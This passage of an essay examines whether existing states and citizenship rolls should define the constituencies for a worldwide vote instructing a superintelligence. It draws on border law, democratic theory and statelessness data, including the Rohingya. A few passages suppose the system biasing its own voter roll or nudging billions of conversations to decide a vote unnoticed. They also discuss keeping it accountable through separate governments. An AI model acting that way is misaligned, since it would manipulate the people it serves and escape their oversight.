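
Border disputes have caused many wars, and international law has a rule meant to prevent some of them. Under *uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess", a newly independent state keeps the boundaries it had at independence, even if they were only administrative lines within an empire. The new states of Spanish America were apparently the first to use the rule. In 1964, African heads of state meeting in Cairo pledged to respect the borders their countries had at independence.

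Mali and Upper Volta agreed in 1983 to let the International Court of Justice settle their border on this basis. They disagreed even about its length, which Upper Volta put at 1,380 kilometres and Mali at 1,297. In December 1985, with the case still before the court, they fought a short war over the disputed strip.

Five judges then tried to work out where the French administrative line had run in 1959 and 1960, not to improve on it. They wrote that *uti possidetis* "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". The evidence was poor. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, the region was partly unknown, the maps showed no indisputable frontier, and none of them officially illustrated the key French texts. The judges pieced the line together from those texts and the better maps, and divided two pools equally between the countries.

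The judges said the rule was meant to prevent "fratricidal struggles" over frontiers after the colonial power withdraws. They acknowledged that it seems to conflict outright with the right of peoples to self-determination. But they answered that African states had deliberately chosen to keep the colonial borders because they needed stability to survive, develop and consolidate their independence.

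Both countries accepted the ruling, a joint commission marked out the border, and Sovereign Limits' *Burkina Faso–Mali* describes relations between the two governments as generally stable. Elsewhere in Africa, wars between states over territory have been fairly rare. Somalia, which had rejected the Cairo pledge, invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to take a region where many Somalis lived. This record is some evidence that the rule helps keep the peace, but it's hard to know how much. Ethiopia and Eritrea both said they respected their colonial boundary, yet tens of thousands of people died in their war of 1998–2000 over where it ran. Fixed borders may also have caused some of Africa's many civil wars by keeping hostile groups in one state.

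It's also unclear why a rule about territory should apply to voting. The Kurds could answer a superintelligence's questions as one constituency while Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria kept all their land. A natural reply is that these governments wouldn't believe their land was safe. Turkey's government would probably see a Kurdish constituency as a step towards a Kurdish state. Under territorial self-rule it might be right, since each place's constituency would decide what the superintelligence does there. The peace argument is therefore strong for self-rule and weaker for a citizenry vote. It hardly matters for a person count, where no group gives a separate answer.

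The fixed date in *uti possidetis* would be useful whatever the constituencies are, because if the date is in the past, no one can gain votes by changing who is counted. If each state had a vote and the list closed next year, a government could try to get extra votes by splitting off friendly new states. As a partial precedent, the Soviet Union obtained three seats in the United Nations General Assembly in 1945, one for itself and one each for Ukraine and Byelorussia, which it controlled. A head count at a future date would be worse, because a group could gain weight by reducing other groups' numbers.

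### Registers, ballots and officials

States are also the only organisations that already have what is needed to consult most of the world's adults: lists of names, ways to stop people answering twice, and staff to collect and count the answers. In India's 2024 general election, for example, about 642 million people voted, out of about 968 million registered. Building a new system on that scale would take years.

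Some citizen registers have large gaps, and some governments don't hold honest elections. A superintelligence might be able to do better by contacting everyone directly, but it would then be drawing up the list of people it is supposed to obey, and a mistake or bias in the system could also affect the list. It would be safer to start from records that existed before the system did and that many separate authorities keep. The superintelligence could then help find gaps, with people checking its corrections.

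A count of individuals would use the same registers, polling stations and officials as a count by country, so good registers aren't a reason to treat each country as a unit. The administrative argument supports using what states have built, but it isn't a reason for or against giving Burkina Faso, for example, an answer of its own.

### Who accepts existing borders?

All these arguments are more convincing if existing borders are widely accepted, but it matters who accepts them. Governments mostly recognise each other's borders, partly because each wants the others to recognise its own. The consent that the International Court of Justice relied on also came from states. When Mali and Upper Volta signed their agreement in September 1983, both were led by men who had taken power in coups, Moussa Traoré in Mali in 1968 and Thomas Sankara in Upper Volta just the month before. The agreement is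 therefore weak evidence of what the people living along the border wanted.

The people inside a state may not accept its borders even when every government does. In 2012 Tuareg rebels declared northern Mali an independent state called Azawad, which no government recognised. Independence referendums are better evidence of popular opinion than rebellions. About 49% of voters in Quebec supported sovereignty in 1995, and about 45% in Scotland supported independence in 2014. About 99% of voters in southern Sudan chose independence in 2011, and South Sudan became a state that year. About 93% of voters in Iraqi Kurdistan chose it in 2017, but the region remained part of Iraq.

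These places aren't a fair sample, because such votes usually happen only where an independence movement is already strong. They show that acceptance is missing in some places, but not how common this is. Most regions have never voted on the question, and that shouldn't be counted as either consent or dissent. Arrhenius lists several disputes of this kind and was worried by how quickly they had multiplied since his 2005 paper on the subject.

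People can also accept a border for some purposes and not others. Arrhenius cites an estimate that 96% of Catholics and 52% of Protestants in Northern Ireland voted for the Good Friday Agreement. Many of those Catholics still wanted a united Ireland but were willing to live with the border for the time being, under an agreement that allowed a later vote to remove it. Political parties that oppose a border also differ in how far they accept it in practice. The Scottish National Party wants independence but takes its seats in the British Parliament, while Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, refuses to take the seats it wins there.

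For a world vote, a survey could ask people whether they would be willing to answer through the state they have now. Many Scottish nationalists probably would, while a supporter of Kurdish independence might well refuse to answer as an Iraqi. We would learn more about this from the survey than from recognition between governments.

### A starting point or a fair final answer

Existing borders are much easier to defend as a starting point than as a fair final answer. A starting point has to be available, hard to rig and acceptable to enough of the parties that matter, and the list of states does fairly well on all three. A fair final answer would need a reason for people to keep answering in these particular groups, and none of the practical arguments provides one. Burkina Faso has its own government because of the 1947 law, but that is no reason for its more than 20 million people to have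 one joint opinion about the future of humanity.

Arrhenius similarly accepts that existing territories may be a useful rule of thumb for deciding who votes in some cases, but he rejects them as a general principle because they ignore who is affected. Sweden, for example, built its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, all of which lay within 40 kilometres. Danes had almost no democratic say over where the plant went or when it closed. They would at least take part in a worldwide vote, so this objection is most serious for territorial self-rule.

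Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point, "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want", so he warns against including steps that are hard to reverse. His example is a rule requiring compromise, which people can hardly ever remove if doing so also requires compromise. A list of states has the same weakness if changing it needs every state's consent, because any state that would lose influence can block the change. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave five countries permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. All five must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, and the same five seats are still permanent more than eighty years later.

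## Whether democracy itself needs state boundaries

The practical arguments would hold even if states were poor groups for making decisions. Some democratic theorists make the stronger claim that people can govern themselves as equals only within a stable and limited public, and that existing states are the best such publics available. If they are right, the list of states could be more than a starting point.

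Song, a political theorist at Berkeley, gives the fullest version of this claim. She opposes the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision binds.

### From equality to the state

Song's argument begins with a dispute about what democracy is. The economist Joseph Schumpeter treated it as a method for making decisions, and refused to call a society undemocratic merely because it excluded people by religion, sex or race. Dahl objected that by this standard Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Song agrees with Dahl, arguing that democracy includes the idea that nobody is intrinsically superior to anybody else, so political equality is part of democracy. On this view, a society without political equality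 is to that extent undemocratic, even if it votes often.

Political equality requires equal ballots, the same freedoms of speech, assembly and religion, and roughly the same chance of influencing decisions. Differences in money, knowledge and motivation make those chances unequal, and they make each other worse. Someone with two jobs has little time to study a tax bill, and people who can't follow a debate have less reason to join it.

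In Song's argument, solidarity helps to keep people equal but isn't part of the definition of democracy. Song uses the word to mean that people give each other's interests some weight for their own sake. People will give up a strongly held position to reach an agreement only if they expect others to do the same for them later. Richer people also need some concern for poorer people before they will support programmes that reduce economic inequality, such as food stamps.

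Song then gives three reasons for drawing the public's boundary where the state's boundary is:

- The state sets out one public account of everyone's rights, and has the courts and police to enforce it.
- Its institutions are the main place where people have come to trust each other enough to take part in politics.
- Its elected representatives know in advance whom they answer to.

She calls this role of the state "historically contingent but morally relevant". On this view, it doesn't matter that a French law gave Burkina Faso its borders, as long as the state now does these three things. But soldiers seized power there twice in 2022, and a government that jails its critics isn't securing the rights on which the argument depends. Song's reasons support democratic states, and perhaps states that could become democratic, but they can't justify including every existing state.

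### Shifting publics and a world public

If each decision had its own electorate, made up of the people it affects, then a dam on the Mekong, a fishing quota in the North Atlantic and a tariff on steel would have three different electorates. Song calls this constant change of electorate the problem of *stability*. Somebody would have to work out whom each decision affects, and she expects that most political argument would be about who gets a say. People who come together for a single vote also have little time to learn about the issue or build trust, and no later vote in which to return a favour.

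Some decisions affect nearly everyone, so their electorate would be the whole world, which raises the problem of *size*. Song quotes Rousseau's view that social bonds loosen as they stretch, and she cites studies showing that voter turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta. But the real difference in those studies is between very small countries and all the others. She also discusses a study by the economist Andrew Rose, which found that larger countries scored higher on a standard index of democracy. Song objects that the index is too lenient, because it rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in federal elections. Her objection to the index is fair, but it doesn't show that larger countries do worse.

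A democratic world state would at least have a fixed electorate, and could leave many decisions to local governments. Song still rejects it because she shares Kant's fear that a single world power would become a tyranny, and worries that it would impose one way of life on very different cultures. It would also give each person a smaller voice than any existing state does. She concedes that communications technology could reduce some of these difficulties.

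For problems that cross borders, she prefers remedies that leave states in place. States could sign treaties limiting the harm they do to outsiders, or give foreign representatives seats in their parliaments, with or without a vote. They could also bring together randomly chosen citizens of the countries concerned. For instance, Americans and Mexicans could meet to discuss migration.

This is awkward for anyone using Song's argument to defend a worldwide vote organised by state. If all countries vote on whether people should go on dying of old age, the demos is humanity, even if each country reports its own result. Most of Song's points about size count against holding such a vote at all. Her argument fits territorial self-rule much better, with governments negotiating over whatever they can't decide separately. Miller likewise thinks rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even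 when no public controls them democratically.

### Equality over many decisions

Miller reaches a similar but more conditional view of states. He takes political equality to mean an equal chance to influence decisions, which a single vote can rarely provide because the minority usually gets nothing. Over a series of votes, people can expect to win some and lose some.

Suppose a group makes ten decisions, each by a vote of 60% to 40%. If the majority consists of different people each time, a typical member wins about six of the ten. If the same 60% win every time, the other 40% lose all ten, even though every vote counts equally. Miller therefore wants boundaries drawn around people whose interests are so intertwined that no permanent majority forms. He thinks existing states often meet this standard, but a society in which one cultural group always outvotes another does not.

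If a state fails the test, Miller's argument supports changing it. A region might secede, two countries with closely linked interests might merge, or a decision might move to a higher or lower level of government. Song also accepts some changes to correct a historical injustice or to help a minority that always loses.

Solidarity matters to Miller partly because a democracy can't rely mainly on force. People who lose a vote have to obey the result willingly, out of respect for others who would do the same. Some theorists think any group can develop this willingness by cooperating for long enough, while others think the group first needs a shared identity, such as a national culture. In *Does Liberal Democracy Presuppose a Cultural Nation?*, Abizadeh (2002) criticises four common arguments that liberal democracy requires a single national culture. If cooperation is enough, people in different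 countries could also develop solidarity through shared institutions, and the case for keeping publics national would weaken over time.

### Can a public fix its own limits?

Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and its Kin*, argues that neither nationalism nor democracy can establish who belongs to the demos independently of politics. A democracy can't settle the question by voting, because it would first have to decide who may vote on it, and so on without end. Nationalists think a shared culture marks out the people before politics begins, but political power itself shapes cultures. Nationalists who still want a boundary independent of politics end up relying on ethnicity. Abizadeh concludes that the demos has no limits in principle.

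Abizadeh doesn't conclude that all borders should be abolished. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017), an article critical of him, quotes an earlier passage in which he allows that borders may be legitimate if they have a democratic justification. He thinks that justification has to address outsiders as well, because a border also exercises power over the people it keeps out.

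This is a bigger problem for nationalists than for Song, who argues from what states do now and doesn't claim that a people exists before politics. But it does affect whom she has to convince. If existing states are to be the constituencies for a superintelligence, the Kurds and others whom the list divides or leaves out would be owed an argument, even if the governments on the list accept the arrangement.

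In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin (2025) replies to Abizadeh that a state must be able to make a democratic decision without first settling who should make it. On his view, this requires a bounded public, consisting of the state's citizens. He accepts that there may be good reasons of justice to admit more people, but he doesn't think decisions are illegitimate while those reasons are still in dispute. Designers of a world vote would also need a list of voters in advance. But "everyone now alive" also settles who should vote, and it would meet Rodin's requirement if someone could register the people whom states have missed.

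### Who judges membership?

Even a perfect rule for membership needs someone to apply it. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, points out that officials would have to decide the hard cases, and that choosing those officials is itself a political act. If the public chooses them, someone must first decide who belongs to the public, which is the original question. If experts choose them, the choice lacks the democratic authority that the rule was supposed to provide.

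Theuns also thinks Song understates how bad shifting electorates would be. If each law had its own public, two neighbours could live under different laws, and neither could easily find out which laws bound the other. The police would have to enforce a different legal code on each person, or each law would need its own police.

A single world public would avoid this confusion, but Theuns rejects it because people couldn't hold a world government to account. He relies on accountability because he finds Song's appeal to solidarity fragile. Solidarity is at best a means to democracy, and some would call it just another political value for voters to argue about.

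His alternative starts from how democracies arose. People already living under an undemocratic power demanded a share in it, and the result was legitimate because it was better than what it replaced. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to women over 30 and men over 21, which was a great advance then but would be a disgrace today. The standard behind these judgements is that everyone permanently subject to a state's laws should have an equal part in authorising them. This is a sensible way to judge reforms of an existing state, but it's less helpful for a project that would create a new power over people in every state at once.

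### More values than democracy

*Who Should Decide?*, by the philosopher Laura Valentini, separates who should make a decision from how they should make it. For example, a hiring committee should treat candidates fairly, but the candidates don't sit on it. Who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice, on other moral considerations such as promises and rights, and on what is feasible.

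Valentini treats shared identity as a sign that a group may have enough trust and common interest for democracy to work, not as a reason to give someone a vote. She adds that imposing democracy on a deeply divided group can damage the values democracy is meant to serve. This gives Song some support, since humanity as a whole is more divided than almost any country.

Feasibility matters in Valentini's own example. As an Italian living in Britain, she could vote in neither the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union nor that year's American presidential election. She expected the American result to affect her more, yet she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. This was partly because Britain had changed the terms on which she had moved there, and partly because it could easily have included people like her. Giving a vote to everyone affected by an American election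 would be unworkable in the present state system. A superintelligence might make it workable to ask everyone, and excluding people would then need a justification other than difficulty.

### What changes when a superintelligence runs the vote

None of these theorists was writing about a superintelligence. Several of their premises concern what human institutions can manage, and those premises may not hold if a superintelligence collects the answers and carries out the decision.

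Song's premise about rights depends on states being the organisations that can enforce them. A superintelligence acting on humanity's decisions might protect a dissident better than her own government does. But until it was running, states would control whether people could speak freely before the vote.

Theuns's standard supports separate publics today because people live under separate states. But if one system permanently held power over everyone by enforcing decisions everywhere, the same standard would seem to require that everyone share in authorising it, although he thinks a world public can't work.

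The practical side of the stability problem would mostly disappear. The system could estimate whom a dam would affect, contact them in their own languages, and keep track of thousands of overlapping electorates. It could also tell each person which laws applied to her. But Theuns's question about who judges membership would become more serious. A bias could shape the electorate, as it could with a register that the system drew up itself. A slight change in what counts as "affected" could reverse a close vote, and few people could check the calculation. Human courts could set the criteria and hear appeals, but someone would have to decide which courts had that authority.

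For the largest questions, the electorate would hardly shift anyway, because settling other planets or ending death from old age would affect nearly everybody. The main difficulty would be size. Malta has about 355,000 registered voters, and India has some 2,700 times as many. A roll of all the world's adults would be only about six times longer than India's. Song acknowledges that India already faces the problem, and replies that the failings of large states are no reason to make things worse. That's true, but an Indian voter's influence is already so small that making it six times smaller seems a weak reason to rule out a world vote.

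A superintelligence could greatly reduce inequalities in knowledge. A farmer in Malawi could question it for hours, in Chichewa, about what much longer lives would mean for land and inheritance. But voters would then be getting their information from the same system they were supposed to instruct. If it leaned slightly towards one answer across billions of conversations, it could decide the vote without anyone noticing. Newspapers and universities in different countries would offer some protection, provided they didn't all rely on that system too.

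Solidarity is harder to replace. A government that can't force everyone to comply has to offer the losers something, which restrains the majority. A superintelligence that could enforce any decision would make willing compliance less important and remove that restraint. It could suggest fair compromises, but a majority that cared nothing for the minority would have no reason to accept them. In a much richer world, the better-off might give up very little by sharing, which would help, but they would still have to want to share.

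Using states as constituencies doesn't solve this. Japanese voters may feel solidarity with each other, and so may Nigerian voters, but a worldwide vote also needs the two groups to have some concern for each other. National solidarity could improve discussion inside each country before the vote, but it does little to stop a majority of countries from ignoring the rest.

Democracy as Song conceives it also requires people to justify their positions to each other. A superintelligence could translate and summarise everyone's reasons, but people who talked only to the machine would never have to face the people their votes would harm. Song's forums of citizens from different countries would be better for such exchanges, and machine translation would make the forums easier to run. Only a tiny fraction of humanity could attend, so the rest would have to trust that people like them had taken part.

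Song's point about representatives knowing their public matters for a government vote but hardly at all for a person count, because citizens would answer directly. People would still need to hold the superintelligence itself to account. Theuns says that those in power must inform people of their decisions, explain them and justify them. A superintelligence could do all this for every person on earth, in more detail than any government could. But people must also be able to reject a justification and act on that rejection, and a single voter can't do much against such a system. Many separate governments, each with its own experts and the power to withdraw cooperation, would be harder to deceive or capture than one world body, which is a good reason to give states a part in supervising the system even under a person count.

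Miller's point about repeated decisions may be the hardest to address. People can accept losing a vote more easily if they have a fair chance of winning later ones, but some choices put to a superintelligence could be irreversible. If 60% of humanity irreversibly chose a future that the other 40% hated, no later vote would make up for it. Neither better information nor counting votes by country would change this. The designers could delay irreversible steps, require much more than a bare majority for them, or let places choose separately where the effects are local.

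## Stateless people, refugees and others whom citizenship rolls miss or misplace

People who lose an irreversible vote have at least taken part in it. Under the state default, some people couldn't take part at all because no state has them on its roll, and others could do so only through a state they had fled.

### How people join a roll and drop off it

Most people become citizens automatically at birth. Most countries in the Americas give citizenship to nearly everyone born on their territory. Countries elsewhere mainly give it to the children of citizens, and many countries combine the two rules. Foreigners can become citizens later through naturalisation, which usually requires several years of residence and an application that officials can refuse.

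Gaps appear because each country writes its rules separately. Suppose Alder gives citizenship only to people born in Alder, and Birch gives it only to the children of Birch's citizens. If a couple from Alder have a baby in Birch, neither country's law makes the baby a citizen, so the baby is stateless. If a couple from Birch have a baby in Alder, both laws do, and the baby is a dual national.

About two dozen countries also don't let women pass citizenship to their children on the same terms as men. A Kuwaiti woman who marries a stateless man, for example, will usually have stateless children, even if the family never leaves Kuwait.

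When a country breaks up, its successor states have to divide its citizens between them, and they may leave some stateless. *Global Trends* (2026), the annual statistical report of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), describes North Macedonia as the first Balkan country to resolve all its known cases of statelessness from the break-up of Yugoslavia. It did so in 2025, more than thirty years after independence.

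Governments also deliberately remove people from citizenship rolls. In 2013 the Dominican Republic's constitutional court ruled that people born there since 1929 to undocumented foreign parents had never been citizens. Most were of Haitian descent. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had naturalised after marrying Kuwaiti men.

A child whose birth nobody recorded may well be a citizen in law, but she may never be able to prove it. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) explains that people need existing documents to get new ones, so someone without a birth certificate can still lack an identity card decades later.

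### Stateless people and refugees

The 1954 Convention Relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State under the operation of its law". The 1951 Refugee Convention, which a 1967 protocol extended, defines a refugee as someone outside her own country who has a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" there because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. She must also be unable to get that country's protection, or unwilling to seek it because of that fear. The definition also covers people with no nationality who have fled the country where they used to live, so someone can be both stateless and a refugee.

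Côte d'Ivoire has about 931,000 stateless people, many of them descended from labourers who came from what is now Burkina Faso under French rule. For part of that time, much of what is now Burkina Faso belonged to the colony of Côte d'Ivoire, so some of those labourers never crossed a colonial border. Their stateless grandchildren may have lived in Côte d'Ivoire all their lives, but they have no constituency under the state default.

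An Eritrean refugee in Ethiopia does have a state, but Eritrea's government has never held a national election. In a vote among governments, it would vote on her behalf. In a vote among citizens, she would need a ballot from Eritrean officials. Eritrean consulates have made people who left illegally sign a statement of regret before helping them, so she might reasonably prefer not to vote.

### How many people are missing

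UNHCR estimates that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025, roughly the population of Panama. Seven in ten live in Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Thailand or Myanmar. During the year, 46,100 people acquired a nationality or had one confirmed. At that rate, it would take almost a century for all 4.5 million to do so, even if nobody else became stateless.

The true number is probably much higher. Only 100 of the 190 countries for which UNHCR has statistics supplied figures on statelessness, and the others include countries with known stateless populations. A government that denies that a group belongs in the country has little reason to count it. The total also depends on how hard officials look. The counts in Bangladesh and Malaysia rose in 2025 mainly because officials registered people who had arrived in earlier years. Some error goes the other way, because the estimate includes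 people of "undetermined nationality", some of whom may turn out to be citizens of a country.

Refugees are far more numerous, at 41.6 million, about the population of Canada. This total is broader than the 1951 definition of a refugee, as it includes 6 million Palestine refugees, served by a separate UN agency, and 7.2 million "other people in need of international protection", most of them from Venezuela. Nearly one in five Venezuelans is now abroad as a refugee or in need of such protection.

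About 70% of refugees in UNHCR's care belong to groups that have been in exile for at least five years. Host countries gave citizenship or permanent residence to 93,500 refugees in 2025, while about 305,000 children a year are born as refugees. A scheme that assumed refugees were only briefly displaced would be wrong about most of them.

Missing paperwork affects many more people than statelessness does. UN Geneva (2024) reports that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, found 150 million children under five whose births were not registered. Another 50 million were registered but had no birth certificate, according to The Standard's *Gaps in birth registration leave 150 million children*. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people of all ages, or one person in ten, lack official proof of identity. eTrade for all, a trade-development partnership, notes that this is down from just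 over a billion in 2017. More than half of the 800 million are children.

Most of these people are citizens who can't prove it, and their governments could fix this without changing any law. Burkina Faso, for example, issued 25,800 birth certificates in 2025 to people at risk of statelessness.

Leaving out people whom citizenship rolls miss would usually have little effect on a world vote. Fewer than 400 million adults lack proof of identity, which is at most about 7% of the world's adults. If their support for some proposal were 20 percentage points lower than everyone else's, leaving them all out would raise its share of the vote by about 1.4 points. That could change the result only if the vote were close. Leaving out 4.5 million stateless people would hardly ever change the result. A better reason than accuracy to include them is that the superintelligence would have as much power over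 them as over anyone else.

### The Rohingya under each design

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. A 1982 law left them off the list of recognised ethnic groups and made many of them stateless, as Prachatai English explains. They lost their other political rights more gradually. Many Rohingya voted in 2010 with temporary identity papers called white cards, but the government cancelled them in 2015, before the next general election. The 2014 census missed about a million people in Rakhine, most of them Rohingya, because officials refused to record anyone as Rohingya.

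In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenting judges had no doubt that serious abuses took place, but thought the army might have meant to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively rather than destroy them. In its judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court examined Myanmar's citizenship rules and its restrictions on birth certificates under the heading of discriminatory laws and policies, and it considered discriminatory legislation when deciding whether Myanmar had intended genocide.

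About 1.8 million Rohingya are stateless, 41% of all the stateless people in UNHCR's figures. About 1.2 million of these Rohingya are refugees in Bangladesh.

In a vote among governments, Myanmar's would represent the country. It called the international court's genocide ruling a "great disappointment", according to *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026), and it would have no reason to report what the Rohingya want. Bangladesh's government has sheltered them, but it answers to Bangladeshis and wants the refugees to go home. If each country's votes depended on its resident population, the refugees would increase Bangladesh's influence without having any themselves. Similarly, the United States once gave southern states extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of their enslaved people.

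The Rohingya would do no better in a vote by citizens, because most of them are citizens of neither country and so could not vote in either.

A person count that used only citizen registers would also leave them out, but this would be easy to fix. Bangladesh and UNHCR already hold biometric records, such as fingerprints, of refugees in the camps, and the organisers could add those records to the world roll without anyone having to decide which country the refugees belong to.

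Territorial self-rule is the most dangerous design for stateless people and refugees. If a superintelligence deferred to Myanmar's people on who may live there, and only citizens counted as its people, it could end up enforcing the exclusion of the Rohingya. Defining the people as residents would help the Rohingya still in Rakhine, but not the 1.2 million in Bangladesh, who aren't residents because the army expelled them.

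Many of the refugees want to return to Myanmar, so we can't assume that they would like to join Bangladesh's roll. ABC News' *Rohingya refugees rally in Bangladesh camps to demand safe return to Myanmar* (2026) reports that tens of thousands rallied in the camps in August 2026 to demand a safe return. A study by the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC found that 82% of young Rohingya would go back if they got citizenship and equal rights, according to the news site bdnews24 (2026). The court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, but AsiaOne's *Myanmar's Rohingya win landmark genocide ruling, but return home remains distant* (2026) suggests that this is unlikely to happen soon.

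Myanmar, which expelled these Rohingya refugees, also has a say in which of them count as returning residents. Bangladesh sent it a list of about 800,000 names, and by August 2026 Myanmar said it had verified more than 300,000 of them, according to CNA's *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026).

### Foreign residents, citizens abroad and dual nationals

The UN estimated that 304 million people were living outside their country of birth in 2024. Many have become citizens where they live, but many haven't. In the United Arab Emirates, about nine in ten residents are foreigners. In a citizenry vote, the remaining tenth would decide the country's answer, and an Indian electrician in Dubai would have to vote with India. That might be difficult, since Indians abroad had to travel home to vote in the 2024 election.

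In a person count, it wouldn't matter which country gave him the ballot. Under self-rule, he would have a say where he lives only if residents counted, like the citizen of Cedar who lives in Alder. Song is open to letting resident foreigners vote, as long as this is compatible with political equality among the existing citizens. That condition is hard to apply where the newcomers would outnumber the citizens nine to one.

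Citizenship rolls can also include people abroad who have little connection to the country. Until 2025, Italy put no limit on how many generations of emigrants' descendants could claim citizenship. A man in Buenos Aires whose great-great-grandfather left Genoa could therefore help to decide, under self-rule, what a superintelligence does in Genoa. Sweden has a more sensible rule for its own elections. Citizens abroad can vote if they have ever lived there, but they must renew their registration every ten years.

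Some dual nationals could vote twice. In 2014 Giovanni di Lorenzo, the editor of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, said on television that he had voted twice in that year's European Parliament election, once as an Italian and once as a German. This was illegal, but neither country's officials had noticed. A second vote is clearly an error in a person count but less clearly one in a citizenry vote, because a dual national belongs to both publics. It still gives them more influence than someone with one citizenship. The organisers could make dual nationals choose one country or give them half a vote in each. Either rule would require states to compare their registers, which many governments would be reluctant to share.

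### Counting people where they live

The simplest fix is to list residents instead of citizens. This would give stateless people in Côte d'Ivoire and foreigners in Dubai a constituency, and it would remove most double votes, because few people have two main homes.

But governments can tamper with lists of residents too. In 1992 officials in newly independent Slovenia erased about 25,000 people from the register of permanent residents, most of them people from other parts of Yugoslavia who hadn't applied for Slovenian citizenship in time. Undocumented migrants would also be afraid to sign up, since the list could help the authorities deport them. And counting only current residents rewards governments that expel people, as the Rohingya case shows.

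The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 dealt with expulsion by making people eligible to vote if they appeared in the prewar census of 1991, and it expected them to vote where they had lived then. Roughly 640,000 refugees in more than 50 countries registered for the 1996 elections. The agreement also let people apply to vote somewhere else. Bosnian Serb authorities exploited this by pressing displaced Serbs to register in towns from which other groups had fled, and the organisers postponed the local elections as a result.

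A past date would be harder to use for the Rohingya, because the last census before their expulsion left most of them out. Organisers would have to rely on old household lists, white cards and testimony. They would also need a rule for children born in the camps, probably one that puts them on their parents' roll.

### Bauböck's stakeholder principle

The political theorist Bauböck, in *Morphing the Demos into the right shape*, compares membership by birth with membership by residence and argues that democracies need to combine them. Under his stakeholder principle, people have a claim to citizenship in a political community if their freedom and well-being depend on how well it governs itself. This is narrower than giving citizenship to everyone the community affects. Bauböck combines this principle with two others, which Pellegrino (2018) sets out in *The circumstances and context of bounded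 democracy*: decision-makers should consider the interests of everyone a decision affects, and a state should protect everyone subject to its laws.

For states, Bauböck defends citizenship by birth because officials can check it easily and rulers can't readily give it to supporters or take it from opponents. He thinks long-term foreign residents should be able to naturalise if they want to, without passing further tests. He would even consider automatically making stateless people citizens of the country where they have long lived, because having no citizenship leaves them so vulnerable. He also thinks emigrants' descendants should stop inheriting citizenship after a couple of generations abroad.

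The table compares where several people would belong under each kind of roll. The stakeholder column is an interpretation, since the principle doesn't settle every case.

| Person | Citizenship | Residence | Stakeholder principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh | Nowhere | Bangladesh | Myanmar, and perhaps Bangladesh |
| Stateless man born and living in Côte d'Ivoire | Nowhere | Côte d'Ivoire | Côte d'Ivoire |
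| Eritrean refugee, ten years in Sweden, not naturalised | Eritrea | Sweden | Eritrea, and Sweden if she applies |
| Indian electrician, fifteen years in Dubai | India | United Arab Emirates | India, and the Emirates if he applies |
| Distant descendant of an Italian emigrant, in Buenos Aires | Argentina and Italy | Argentina | Argentina |

The stakeholder principle is most convincing here, especially for the Rohingya, who keep their claim on Myanmar despite living elsewhere. Its main weakness is that it depends on states to change their laws. Myanmar would have to accept the Rohingya, and the Emirates would have to let millions of foreigners naturalise. If governments refused, somebody else would have to judge who has a stake in which country. The principle also allows more dual citizenship than a roll of residents does, so a world vote would still need a rule against counting people twice.

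Bauböck holds that democracy needs bounded communities, partly because democracy exists to settle disagreements and territorial borders keep people with different views together. Pellegrino replies that ancient Greek democracies were fairly uniform in outlook, and that people can have reason to want a say even where everyone agrees. If he is right, the case for separate national rolls is weaker, but Bauböck's rules could still be the best way to draw them up for a scheme that uses them.

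### A constituency for people without a state

Stateless people could instead form a constituency of their own, with a vote alongside the states. Exiles have organised elections without a state. In 2021 about 64,000 Tibetans living outside Tibet, many of them without citizenship, voted for the leader of their exile administration, with a turnout of 77%.

The world's stateless people have little in common except their legal status, unlike the Tibetans, who share a language, a religion and a decades-old exile administration. A joint answer from Rohingya refugees, Ivorian farm workers and hill villagers in Thailand would represent none of them very well, and the Rohingya would be by far the largest group. A Rohingya constituency makes more sense, since its members have shared interests and urgent reasons to defend them. But then the Kurds, most of whom are citizens of some state, could fairly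 ask for their own constituency too.

A separate constituency could also make it easier for governments to exclude people. Myanmar could say the Rohingya already had a vote elsewhere, and a government planning to strip a minority of citizenship could offer the same excuse. Members should therefore keep any claim they have to a place on a state's roll and move to that roll once the state admits them. Even with that protection, the constituency is a poor permanent solution, but it would be much better than no vote if the superintelligence had to act soon.

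### Registration from outside the state

An international body has helped stateless people get identity papers before. In 1921 the Soviet government stripped many Russian exiles of their citizenship, and the following year Fridtjof Nansen, the League of Nations' commissioner for refugees, persuaded governments to issue them a standard certificate. About 450,000 people, mostly Russians and Armenians, received "Nansen passports", which more than 50 governments eventually recognised. The certificate let people prove who they were and travel. It gave them no citizenship or vote, and it worked only because governments agreed to issue and accept it.

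More recently, international organisations have run elections for people abroad. In January 2005 the International Organization for Migration organised voting for Iraqis in 14 countries. About 265,000 people voted, some 95% of those registered but probably less than a quarter of those eligible, because voters had to travel twice to one of a few cities, once to register and once to vote. In the 2011 referendum on South Sudan's independence, about 97% of the roughly 60,000 people registered in eight countries outside Sudan voted. Turnout among registered voters is therefore a poor measure of how many people such a vote has missed.

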